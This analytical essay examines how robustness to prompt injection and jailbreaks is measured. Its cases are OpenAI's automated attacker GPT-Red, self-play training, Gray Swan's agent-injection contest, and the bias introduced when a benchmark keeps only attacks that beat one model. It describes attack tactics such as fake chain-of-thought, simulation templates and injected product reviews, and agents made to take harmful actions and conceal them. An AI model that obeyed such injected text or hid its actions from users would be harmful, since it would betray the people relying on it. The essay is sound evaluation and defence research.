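In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training an attacker against a fixed defender had a similar effect, and the attacker did worse against other models. A target trained on such attacks might learn to resist little else.

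To remedy this, OpenAI used many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack. No single tactic worked well against all of them, so the attacker had to probe each one for weaknesses. In a run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that GPT-Red had found against one did not always work against the other eight, which suggests that it was tailoring its attacks to each defender. The evidence that the finished model's attacks are varied is less exact, since it comes mainly from researchers reading them.

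In smaller controlled experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to block its current tactic and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old tactics as it learned new ones.

OpenAI trained the final GPT-Red against its own models up to GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. It then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to training since GPT-5.2, so comparisons between recent OpenAI models do not show the full effect of this approach. For direct injections, Wallace and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1.

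### Tests of GPT-5.6

The table lists the main tests of GPT-5.6, starting with those closest to its training.

| Test | Author of the attacks | Difference from training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direct injections | GPT-Red | New attempts at similar tasks | 0.05% of queries succeeded |
| Saved fake chain-of-thought attacks | A related attacker specialising in them | Possibly little | 95.9% resisted |
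| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Mainly GPT-Red | Stronger attacks or unfamiliar tasks | More than 50% resisted, and up to 89% |
| New indirect injections in a copy of Gray Swan's contest | GPT-Red | Different scenarios and goals | Less than 4% of queries succeeded |
| Replayed attacks from the contest | People | Different authors and scenarios | 100% resisted |

The best result is against attacks from the most distant authors. Robustness does not fall steadily down the table because the tests also differ in how strong the attacks were, whether the author could adapt them, and how OpenAI counted successes.

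The 0.05% rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the target, so an adaptive attacker's early experiments count as failures even if they lead to a successful attack. If GPT-Red averaged 100 queries per scenario, one success in 2,000 queries could mean that it broke 5% of scenarios. The result shows that GPT-5.6 had learned to resist GPT-Red, which wrote its training attacks, on similar tasks, but it is weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks from other authors.

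Resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9%, which shows how much a target can learn about a single tactic. The improvement is real, and it is useful if actual attackers use the tactic. But an early version of GPT-Red discovered the tactic, and GPT-Red used it too, so the test measures how well OpenAI fixed a known weakness.

Wallace and colleagues made a harder test from GPT-Red's own attacks. They measured how often each attack succeeded over several tries against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. A model that had only memorised its training attacks should do badly, so a good result is evidence that it learned something more general.

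However, the split separates attacks only by strength, and both halves have the same author, so a weak attack and a strong one may use the same tactic with different wording. The selection may also make the target look slightly more robust than it is, because some attacks reach the stronger half by luck and would do worse if repeated, even against the original defender. Trying each attack more times would reduce this effect.

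To test whether resistance carries over to new situations, Wallace and colleagues also kept some tasks out of GPT-5.6's training. They held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools. Across the held-out attacks, datasets and domains, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, so in the worst case nearly half of them succeeded. Some of those failures may be errors in the labels or scoring, but the results are still much less reassuring than the 0.05% success rate for direct injections.

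In the copy of Gray Swan's contest, GPT-Red faced scenarios and goals that it had not trained on, and it could revise its attacks against GPT-5.6. This is a stronger test than replaying old attacks, and OpenAI ran it without the extra safeguards around its products. However, GPT-Red had also written the attacks that GPT-5.6 was trained on. OpenAI also had some familiarity with the scenarios, since *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) lists the company among those that helped design the contest.

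The rate of under 4% again counts queries, so it is not comparable with GPT-Red's success in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. If GPT-Red averaged ten queries per scenario and succeeded at most once in each, a rate of 3.77% of queries would mean that it succeeded in 38% of scenarios.

Only the last test in the table used attacks written by people. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the contest attacks, the judge recorded one success, but a person checked it and found the judge was wrong. But the participants wrote those attacks in late 2025 for older models, and they had no chance to study GPT-5.6 and try again. Many of the attacks may also have been fairly weak, since people had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. Perfect resistance to them is therefore little evidence of how the model would do against new human attacks.

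### Newer attacks from outside OpenAI

Later tests with other attacks from Gray Swan were much less favourable. Schneier on Security quotes a benchmark on which GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed 3.1% of the time on a single attempt. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and that Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes.

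Sol's rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts was barely better than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues found steady gains from one model to the next when GPT-Red wrote the attacks, and reported that GPT-Red could reliably break GPT-5.5. One would expect this pattern if GPT-5.6 had mainly learned to resist GPT-Red. The scenarios and scoring also differed, so the use of GPT-Red in both training and testing may not explain the whole difference.

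The three GPT-5.6 models also changed order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rates for indirect injections against each of them.

| Model | GPT-Red's attacks, per query | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

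Luna, the fastest and cheapest model, had the best result against GPT-Red and by far the worst on the outside benchmark. Training on GPT-Red's attacks may have brought all three models to about the same level against GPT-Red without removing differences in their general ability to resist attacks. The rates against GPT-Red are less than a percentage point apart, so their order could be partly chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the larger gaps on the outside benchmark. A buyer who relied on OpenAI's test would see little reason to prefer Sol to Luna, although Luna failed more than twice as often on the outside benchmark.

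The outside benchmark's attacks may also overlap with a tested model's training. Anthropic helped develop the benchmark, and its own Claude Opus 5 had the lowest failure rate. If Anthropic trained Claude on similar attacks, that result would overstate Claude's robustness, just as GPT-Red's tests may overstate GPT-5.6's. The published results do not show whether Anthropic did so.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another outside test of GPT-5.6 Sol, using 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan competitions in early 2026. Sol failed in 27.0% of cases within 15 attempts. These attacks also predate GPT-5.6, which came out in July, so their authors could not adapt them to it.

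According to the security company Penligent, four private red-team organisations spent more than a month testing GPT-5.6 from June 3, 2026, using both human experts and automated methods. Before launch, OpenAI fixed the problems they reported. This testing helps to find weaknesses, but it does not provide an attack success rate for the finished model to compare with GPT-Red's.

### Can resistance spread to other authors?

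Training a target model on one author's attacks may also help it resist attacks from other authors. If the first author's attacks are strong and varied enough, they may cover most of what others would try, and the target model may learn a general rule, such as ignoring instructions inside untrusted text.

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for this. They treat self-play as a game in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, and a judge scores each reply. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, it must score at least zero against the attacker's best prompt. No other prompt can lower the defender's score further, so the defender is safe against all of them.

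The guarantee holds only if the game reaches an equilibrium, the attacker can use any prompt and the judge is always right. Real training does not meet these conditions. An attacking model mostly tries the kinds of prompt it already tends to write, so the defender may never face an attack that a different author would think of immediately.

Liu and colleagues also tested the idea with Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate model judges the exchange. The attacker is rewarded when the defender gives a harmful reply or wrongly refuses a harmless request, and it earns an extra reward for keeping the request's original intent.

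The attacks were 21.8% more varied, by an embedding-based measure, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. The fixed-target attacker wrote similar requests about disinformation campaigns even when it started from unrelated topics. The table compares attack success rates for the original model, a version trained on fixed attacks and a version trained by self-play. Training for the last two also included ordinary conversation.

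| Test set | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 47.8% | 25.1% | 13.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% |
| DAN | 93.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% |
| HarmBench | 65.4% | 26.0% | 22.1% |

Compared with training on fixed attacks, self-play lowered the attack success rate on all four tests, none of which the attacking model had written. However, the gains were largest on the two tests most closely connected to the training. The starting requests came from a separate part of WildJailbreak, and the judge came from the same project as WildGuardTest. The reduction was about 45% on those two tests, 15% on HarmBench and 12% on DAN, which is based on jailbreaks that people shared online.

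The paper's headline improvement of 65.5% on WildJailbreak is also larger than a like-for-like comparison supports, because the self-play model had conversation practice and the model trained on fixed attacks did not. The improvement was 44% when both models had the practice and 23% when neither did. Some of the added safety may come from refusing requests more often. With conversation practice, the self-play model answered 80.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 89.4% for the model trained on fixed attacks.

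Wallace and colleagues found a similar advantage in a controlled experiment with a small GPT-5 model. Defenders trained through self-play became more robust to held-out direct injections than those trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could revise its attacks. Most of the tests used attacks from related OpenAI models, except TensorTrust, which was written by humans. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that self-play beats simpler training than it is that the benefits extend to attacks from unrelated authors.

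The gains in GPT-5.6 also appear limited to certain kinds of attack. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that unfold over several messages. In a test that combined the two, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, although OpenAI regards those results as provisional.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, provides better evidence that resistance can extend to attacks from other authors. OpenAI continued to train with GPT-Red's approach and added new techniques. For one set of jailbreak tests, it took half the prompts from an attacking model that had not written any of the training data, and Astra refused a high proportion overall. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the result depended on training with the same author's attacks. Astra also resisted multi-turn attackers better than earlier models did, and OpenAI describes these attackers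 as quite different from those used in training.

Two indirect-injection tests of Sol and Astra allow a rough comparison between attacks from GPT-Red, the training author, and attacks from outsiders. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded on 3.77% of queries against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a threefold reduction. The different ways of counting probably explain little of this gap. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's rates would be about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold reduction. The outside test also used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the model's own improvement may have been smaller. Astra did become more robust to attacks that GPT-Red had not written, but by much less than GPT-Red's results alone would suggest.

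## When attacks are chosen for beating a particular model

Training a model on one author's attacks makes it look more robust when the same author tests it. Testers create the opposite bias when they keep only the attacks that beat a particular model. That model then looks less robust than models that weren't used to select the attacks, whether people or language models wrote them.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks once each against model X. A hundred of them exploit a weakness of X and succeed half the time, while the other 900 succeed 1% of the time. The tester can expect about 59 successes, 50 from the hundred strong attacks and 9 from the rest, for a success rate of 5.9%. If the tester keeps those 59 attacks as a benchmark and runs them again, about 25 of the 50 strong attacks will succeed and nearly all of the other nine will fail, so the attack success rate against X on the benchmark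 will be about 43%.

Suppose model Y is as robust as X, but its weaknesses are unrelated to X's. Only three or four of the 59 attacks will work on Y, a rate of 5.9%. The benchmark makes X look seven times as easy to attack as Y, although the two are equally robust.

If p is an attack's chance of beating X on a single try, then for attacks that have already beaten X once,

expected replay rate = (mean of p²) ÷ (mean of p),

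with both means taken over all the original attacks. When every attack has the same chance of success, this equals the original rate, and selection does X no harm. The more the attacks differ in strength against X, the further the replay rate rises above the original one.

### Questions written to defeat a model

Researchers met this problem in tests of language understanding before red teaming of chatbots became common. In *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues had people write questions about a short passage while a model tried to answer them. If the model's answer was close enough to the correct one, the person had to try again, so the researchers kept only questions that the model got wrong. They did this with three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions for each.

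People defeated BERT 47.1% of the time. Bartolo and colleagues kept only the questions BERT got wrong, so it scored zero on that set. They then retrained BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF on the same data as the originals, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The retrained BERT gave exactly the right answer to 19.7% of the questions, RoBERTa to 15.7% and BiDAF to 10.7%. About a fifth of BERT's failures therefore came from the quirks of one training run.

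The remaining failures seem to have occurred partly because the questions were hard for any reader and partly because they were hard for BERT in particular. People who had not written the questions matched the expected answer exactly only 59.2% of the time on BERT's set. The scores of BERT and RoBERTa when the researchers trained them only on ordinary questions show that the choice of model also mattered.

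| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| Written to defeat BERT | 24.4% | 31.3% |
| Written to defeat RoBERTa | 17.3% | 16.1% |

BERT and RoBERTa are about equally good on ordinary questions. Each does better than the other on questions people wrote to defeat the other model, though RoBERTa's lead is clear and BERT's is slight. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models as opponents, so that a test depends less on one model's peculiarities.

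Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the effect of changing the model that examples are chosen to beat. They filtered four existing language tests separately with each of 18 models. The filter trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the examples, removes the examples that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few easy ones remain.

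Stronger filtering models generally left harder tests. On one test, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest model filtered the test, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model. When a model filtered its own test, it almost always fell in the ranking, often by several places, and it never rose. Some of the changes in ranking were probably noise, since a few answers can change a model's rank when scores are close, but noise should move models up about as often as down.

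The filter also kept a disproportionate number of disputed examples. In two of the tests, five people had labelled each example, and they agreed less about the remaining examples when the filtering model was stronger. Some of these may have been difficult, while others were ambiguous or mislabelled. A red-team benchmark carries a similar risk, because a tester who saves every apparent success also saves the judge's false positives.

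Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in tests written by people. In two rounds of a test called ANLI, the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored well below chance on their examples, while most other models scored near chance. This evidence is weaker than the filtering results because human writers had targeted only two of the 18 models.

### Gray Swan's contest

The same problem arises with prompt injections, as Gray Swan's competition shows. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved software tools, 15 involved coding and 8 had the model operate a graphical interface. The published success rates exclude four of the 41 scenarios, which belonged to a pilot round.

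The platform's general rules, listed in Gray Swan AI's *Welcome to the Gray Swan Arena*, require participants to write their attacks by hand and forbid sharing them before the prizes are awarded. In this competition, each participant controlled one fixed piece of text, such as a product review or a comment in a file, and the model then had one turn to act. Participants could try an attack, read the model's response and revise the attack before asking for a verdict. The organisers asked companies to turn off any separate filters around their models, and most models ran without extended reasoning.

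To stop participants from favouring well-known models, the organisers gave each person a different set of random model names. The list was sorted alphabetically by those names, so each person also started with an effectively random model selected. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher success rates.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5% of attempts, and participants broke it in every scenario. They broke Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate (0.5%), in only 13 of 37. Success rates also varied by kind of task, from 4.82% with software tools to 3.13% with graphical interfaces and 2.51% with coding. Gemini's rate was the highest in large part because of graphical interfaces, where 16.2% of attempts against it succeeded.

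The 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios, and examined the five groups that worked most widely. In each of four groups, a single person had written every attack. The largest group contained 63 attacks built on one template, which presented the conversation to the model as a simulation. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

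The number of successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time that participants discovered templates of this kind. The success rate against a model may therefore have depended partly on whether one inventive person happened to choose that model. The results are also less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because thousands of attempts by one person with a favourite template are not independent. The published 95% confidence interval for tool scenarios, 4.68% to 4.96%, appears to treat them as if they were. A fairer estimate of the uncertainty would account for how much the rates might change with a different group of participants.

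The models' ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates. The ranking stayed largely the same throughout the competition, and even the most robust models kept failing at a fairly steady pace.

### Replaying the successful attacks

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks, taking up to nine successful ones for each pairing of a model and a scenario. They ran each attack once against all 13 models in the competition, including the one it had beaten, and against two models that had not taken part, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without extended reasoning. Four of the 15 models could not read images, so they faced only 2,449 of the attacks.

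Attack success rates were much higher than in the competition, as expected, since every attack had already worked at least once. They ranged from 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. The rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the competition, was 45%, lower than against Qwen or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The limit of nine attacks per scenario may partly explain this, because it reduced the weight of the graphical tasks on which Gemini had done very badly.

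How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it came from.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks in benchmark | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

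Attacks that had beaten the most robust model worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, but attacks that had beaten Qwen almost never worked on the most robust models. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for weaker models.

That is plausible, but the 44 attacks taken from Opus may transfer well partly because they come from scenarios in which any model is easy to break. Participants broke Opus in only about a third of the scenarios, and those were probably the easiest. A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing attacks from Opus and from Qwen within the same scenarios.

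Whoever chooses the source of the attacks can greatly influence the scores. In a benchmark made only of Qwen's attacks, the attack success rate would be 0% against Opus and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, so both models would look almost perfectly robust and nearly identical. In a benchmark made only of the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus, the rate against Sonnet would be at least 44%. Opus, the most robust model in the competition, would fail at least half the time and rank behind at least one other model. The gap between them could be as small as three attacks, but Opus would no longer have its large lead.

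The actual benchmark favours robust models because it contains few of the attacks that beat them. About 70% of its attacks were chosen for beating one of seven weaker models, and 1.6% were chosen for beating Opus. If all 13 models had accounted for equal shares, and each model's attacks had worked as often as they did in the replay, the success rate against Opus would have been at least 4.8% instead of 2.5%.

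Including attacks chosen for having beaten a model raises the attack success rate measured against it. The replay produced about 67 successes against Opus, and at least 22 of them came from the 44 attacks chosen for having beaten it. Without those 44, the success rate against Opus would be 1.7% or less. The effect is large in relative terms because few other attacks worked on Opus. For a model like Qwen, which failed about half the time against attacks from all sources, removing the attacks chosen for having beaten it would probably change the rate little.

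The same arithmetic helps in judging the two models added after the competition. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 344 of them were in the benchmark because they had beaten the older model. If all 344 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro again and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, leaving them out would lower the older model's rate to about 37% and raise the newer model's to about 18%. Even in this case, where selection has its largest possible effect, it explains only part of the difference, and the newer model resisted the remaining attacks much better.

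With Kimi K2, the selection bias puts the version that did better at a disadvantage. The benchmark includes 211 attacks that had already succeeded against the version with extended reasoning, yet that version still had a lower attack success rate, 30% compared with 35% for the version without it. The real benefit of reasoning for this model may therefore be larger than five percentage points.

Dziemian and colleagues published only a small part of the benchmark, consisting of 95 attacks that beat Qwen but did not work on any of the closed models. This was presumably because publishing attacks that work on commercial products would be risky. Anyone who used the public set to compare Qwen with those closed models would find that every closed model had a perfect record. Like BERT's score of zero, that result would follow entirely from how the researchers chose the items.

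### Attacks that fail on their own source

An attack that has beaten a model once often fails when it is tried on the same model again. In the replay, at least half of the saved attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked on them again, and Dziemian and colleagues report similar rates for some of the less robust models.

Chance accounts for much of this, because models choose their words partly at random. In a contest with thousands of attempts, some attacks that work only one time in five will succeed, and most of those will fail when replayed once. The judge may also have mistakenly counted some of the original attempts as successes and not repeated the mistake on replay. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that testing each attack only once can be unreliable and would have preferred to run each one several times.

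However, an attack that fails when replayed may still work if someone sends it several more times, so a failed replay does not mean that the weakness has gone. Nguyen and colleagues, who experimented with repeated plain requests, suggest that safety training may only make a harmful answer unlikely, so a model that refuses once can still give one when asked again. They recommend reporting how often a model fails over repeated tries.

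Testers can also clean up a benchmark by replaying attacks on the source model and keeping only those that work several times. This removes lucky successes and many of the judge's mistakes. But it makes the bias against the source model worse, since the remaining attacks are those that exploit its weaknesses most reliably. In the example of models X and Y, keeping only attacks that had beaten X twice would raise X's expected rate on the next replay from 43% to about 50%, while Y's would stay at 5.9%.

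### Selecting on several models

Choosing attacks that beat several models can keep a benchmark from depending on one model's weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) used automated methods to write a large pool of jailbreaks and tried them on four small open models. They chose 500 that had worked on as many of the four as possible. On other models, these succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a random sample from the same pool. Attacks that beat several models evidently tend to work on others as well.

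Attacks with higher success rates made the benchmark worse at distinguishing models. With the random sample, the 95% confidence intervals of the success rates did not overlap for 39 of the 45 pairs of models. With the most successful jailbreaks, the number fell to 32, because most attacks worked on most models. When nearly every attack works, as on the benchmark from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the models' scores can barely differ. Zhang and colleagues balanced success and separation better by choosing the best jailbreaks for each harmful goal in turn, which gave a success rate of 73.3% and separated 38 pairs.

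They also looked for bias against the models used to select the attacks and found little. They rebuilt the benchmark without the two Llama models, then without the Gemma model, and checked whether related models looked more robust.

| Model tested | Success rate with its relatives in the selection | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 8B RR | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% |
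| Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% |

All four rates fell, as expected if selection had been slightly unfair to these families, but the changes were small and only one model moved in the ranking, by one place. Three of the four models were so easy to attack that bias could have raised their rates only slightly. The rate for Llama 3 8B RR, the most robust model in the comparison, fell by a fifth. The test also concerns relatives of the models used for selection, and the effect on the selecting models themselves should be larger. That disadvantage need not make a model the worst in the table, and 10 of 13 other models had higher attack success rates than the average of the four used for selection. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to Llama 2, an unusually cautious model that also refuses many harmless requests.

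MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, excludes from testing any model that helped to write or tune the attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain that testing such a model could put it at an unfair disadvantage. They tried different settings for each attack on three models and kept the ones that worked best, so under this rule those three models should not be among the eight systems they tested.

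One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had helped to tune the attacks and write the prompts for one attack, and the team noticed this only after running the tests. They kept the result and warned that it might make the model look easier to attack than it is. The attack Qwen helped write made up about one eleventh of the model's test. If the model gave unsafe answers to 30% of all the attacks, for example, leaving out that attack could lower the figure by at most 7 percentage points. This limit does not cover the tuning, which may have made the other attacks more effective against Qwen as well.

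The team also chose which harmful requests to turn into attacks by first sending them to 12 systems without any jailbreak. They kept a request only if at least two systems gave an unsafe answer, and favoured those that most systems had handled safely. This avoids requests that no model would answer and those that nearly every model would. But it also selects for the particular weaknesses of whichever two or three systems failed. Any of those systems tested later would probably look less safe than usual even without a jailbreak, which could distort the comparison between its ordinary behaviour and its behaviour under attack.

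### How attack sets age

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier as models improve. Bartolo and colleagues saw this with questions people wrote to defeat BiDAF, the weakest of their three models. After training on ordinary questions and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa answered 59.8% of these questions exactly, close to the human score of 62.6%, which left little room for a better model to show its advantage.

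Jailbreaks similarly become less effective over time. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates of the attacks they tested. They point out that some of the attacks were several years old and may have worked better on the models of the time, although different definitions of success also played a part. The attacks saved from Gray Swan's competition in late 2025 now rarely work on recent Gemini models or some versions of Claude.

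Saved attacks may work less well on newer models because the models have become more robust in general, or because their developers trained them on those attacks or close copies. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones. This helps companies fix weaknesses, but it also lets them train their next models on exactly the attacks in the benchmark. The selection bias may then reverse within a single generation. The benchmark makes the original model look worse than its rivals, but makes its successor look better than it would against new attacks. A company that compares the two models would overestimate its progress for both reasons.

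A set of attacks goes out of date more slowly if it is kept secret. MLCommons does not reveal which attacks it uses, partly so that developers cannot prepare for them. But even a secret set goes out of date as models improve in general. CAISI sees competitions as a way to avoid this problem, because participants look for new weaknesses in models that already resist known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues hope to hold their competition every quarter. The scenarios stay useful for longer than the attacks, and OpenAI could reuse them with new attacks from GPT-Red.

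Zhang and colleagues propose rebuilding the benchmark automatically whenever new models or attack methods appear. To test whether a rebuilt version would give similar results, they made a second benchmark that shared no jailbreaks with the first. The two versions ranked 41 of 45 pairs of models in the same order. This is encouraging for rankings, but success rates from different versions are harder to compare. If developers use stronger models to select the attacks for a new version, an unchanged model's rate could rise simply because the attacks are better. Testers can check for this by running some older models on the new version.

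## Effort, feedback and incentives in human and machine comparisons

New attacks avoid many of the problems with saved ones. But published comparisons in which people and machines both write new attacks on the same target have produced conflicting results about which writes better attacks. In 2024, human experts did far better than automated attacks against four defences. In 2025, a study of an online hacking platform found that users who automated their attacks solved more challenges than those who worked by hand. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

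Automated attackers improved greatly over those two years, which probably explains part of the change. But the human and machine attackers also differed in their number of tries, the feedback they received and their reasons to persist, and the studies counted success differently.

### What the 13% counts

In its web post announcing GPT-Red, OpenAI describes both figures as shares of scenarios. The company ran the test on its own copy of Gray Swan's late-2025 competition.

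People broke GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the competition scenarios in which it was tested, so 87% cannot be the share in which they failed. Dziemian and colleagues saved at most nine successful attacks per model in each scenario. They saved 109 against GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 scenarios, and it was tested in at most 37. The true share may be much higher, because GPT-5.1 was added only for the second of the two main waves. If that wave contained half of the scenarios, the share was at least 70%.

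The 13% also cannot be the share of human attempts that succeeded, because the highest such share for any model was 8.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the GPT models were among the more robust.

The paper on GPT-Red suggests another reading. Wallace and colleagues compare average attack success rates on a dataset in which each environment came with a human-written attack. They removed that attack and had a model write a new one. Elsewhere, they define the attack success rate as the share of test cases in which at least one attack works. If each test case pairs one environment with one human attack, then 13% is the share of those human attacks that worked on GPT-5.1. A "scenario" in the web post would then be a test case, and the same competition scenario could appear many times with different attacks.

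This is an inference, but it reconciles the two descriptions. It implies that the dataset included many attacks that had never beaten GPT-5.1. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on the GPT models those attacks had beaten, at least half worked again. If the dataset had contained only attacks that had beaten GPT-5.1, far more than 13% should have succeeded, unless OpenAI's settings made the model more robust. OpenAI had received the competition's attacks on its own models and on open ones, so many of the human attacks may have been aimed at other models.

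Another candidate is the success rate across the whole competition, where 12.8% of the attacks that people submitted for judging succeeded. But that figure covers all 13 models, so the match may be a coincidence.

If the 13% does count single human attacks, the two percentages measure different things. A test case counts as a success for GPT-Red if its final attack works after it has practised on the target, while the human figure would describe a typical attack. The choice of unit can make a large difference. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which people broke every agent (100%) but caused only one violation per 25 conversations (4%).

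It is better to compare GPT-Red's 84% with the share of scenarios that people broke, which is at least 35% and possibly much higher. That share is also biased, because it pools many people's efforts. GPT-Red may well be ahead on this measure too, but by an unknown margin.

### Access and training

The results for GPT-5.5 help explain why GPT-Red did so well. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single attack and beat them once it could query GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 wrote the attacks both times, so the improvement came from access to the target, including the extra tries it allows.

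Since GPT-Red is a version of GPT-5.5 trained to attack other models, most of its remaining lead probably comes from that training. It tended to query the target more often than GPT-5.5 did, but it also succeeded more often when both made the same number of queries.

The benefit of this training depended on how hard the task was. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios, with three runs each. The models made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A test with only the easier scenarios would have shown little difference between them.

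The near-tie between GPT-5.5 and the humans comes closest to comparing the attack writers themselves, because both sides appear to have had one attack per test case. But the humans had refined their attacks against live replies, while GPT-5.5 had seen none. On the other hand, GPT-5.5 was writing for this particular test, and many of the human attacks may have been written for other models. The human average also includes beginners, so it is weak evidence of what a skilled red-teamer could do with a single attack.

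### Different conditions for people and GPT-Red

GPT-Red had better tools than the participants, who typed their attacks into a web page. It could write programs that sent many versions of an attack at once. In one example in the paper, it tried five versions five times each before choosing one. It sometimes saw everything the target did in response, and it often saw the probabilities the target had assigned to its words.

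The participants also had less reason to concentrate on GPT-5.1, because anyone who found one model too hard to break could switch to another and still compete for the prizes. GPT-5.1 received the fewest attempts. Dziemian reports that more effort always produced more successful attacks, so participants would probably have broken GPT-5.1 more often if they had spent longer on it.

Humans and GPT-Red may have attacked GPT-5.1 at different reasoning settings. The human competition turned off GPT-5.1's extended reasoning, but the paper does not give the reasoning level used when comparing GPT-Red with humans. In later tests of GPT-5.6 and earlier models, OpenAI used a high level of reasoning and otherwise copied the setting of that comparison. Extra reasoning might have made GPT-5.1 harder to attack, as it seemed to do for Kimi K2, which would make GPT-Red's 84% more impressive. But it might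 also have exposed GPT-5.1 to attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. GPT-Red used such attacks, and they had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies identified in the human competition.

The rule for success may also have differed. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and keep the agent's reply from revealing it. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the action, but only 53% of those also concealed it, which gives the overall success rate of 8.5%. The corresponding share for Claude Opus 4.5 was 24%. Without the concealment requirement, the human success rate would have been about twice as high for Gemini and four times as high for Opus. GPT-Red had an easier task if OpenAI's copy of the competition dropped this requirement, but OpenAI does not explain in its post or paper whether it did.

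Wallace and colleagues do not regard GPT-Red as better than human red-teamers in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. Their test could not measure this ability because it fixed the scenario, the goal and where the attacker could insert text.

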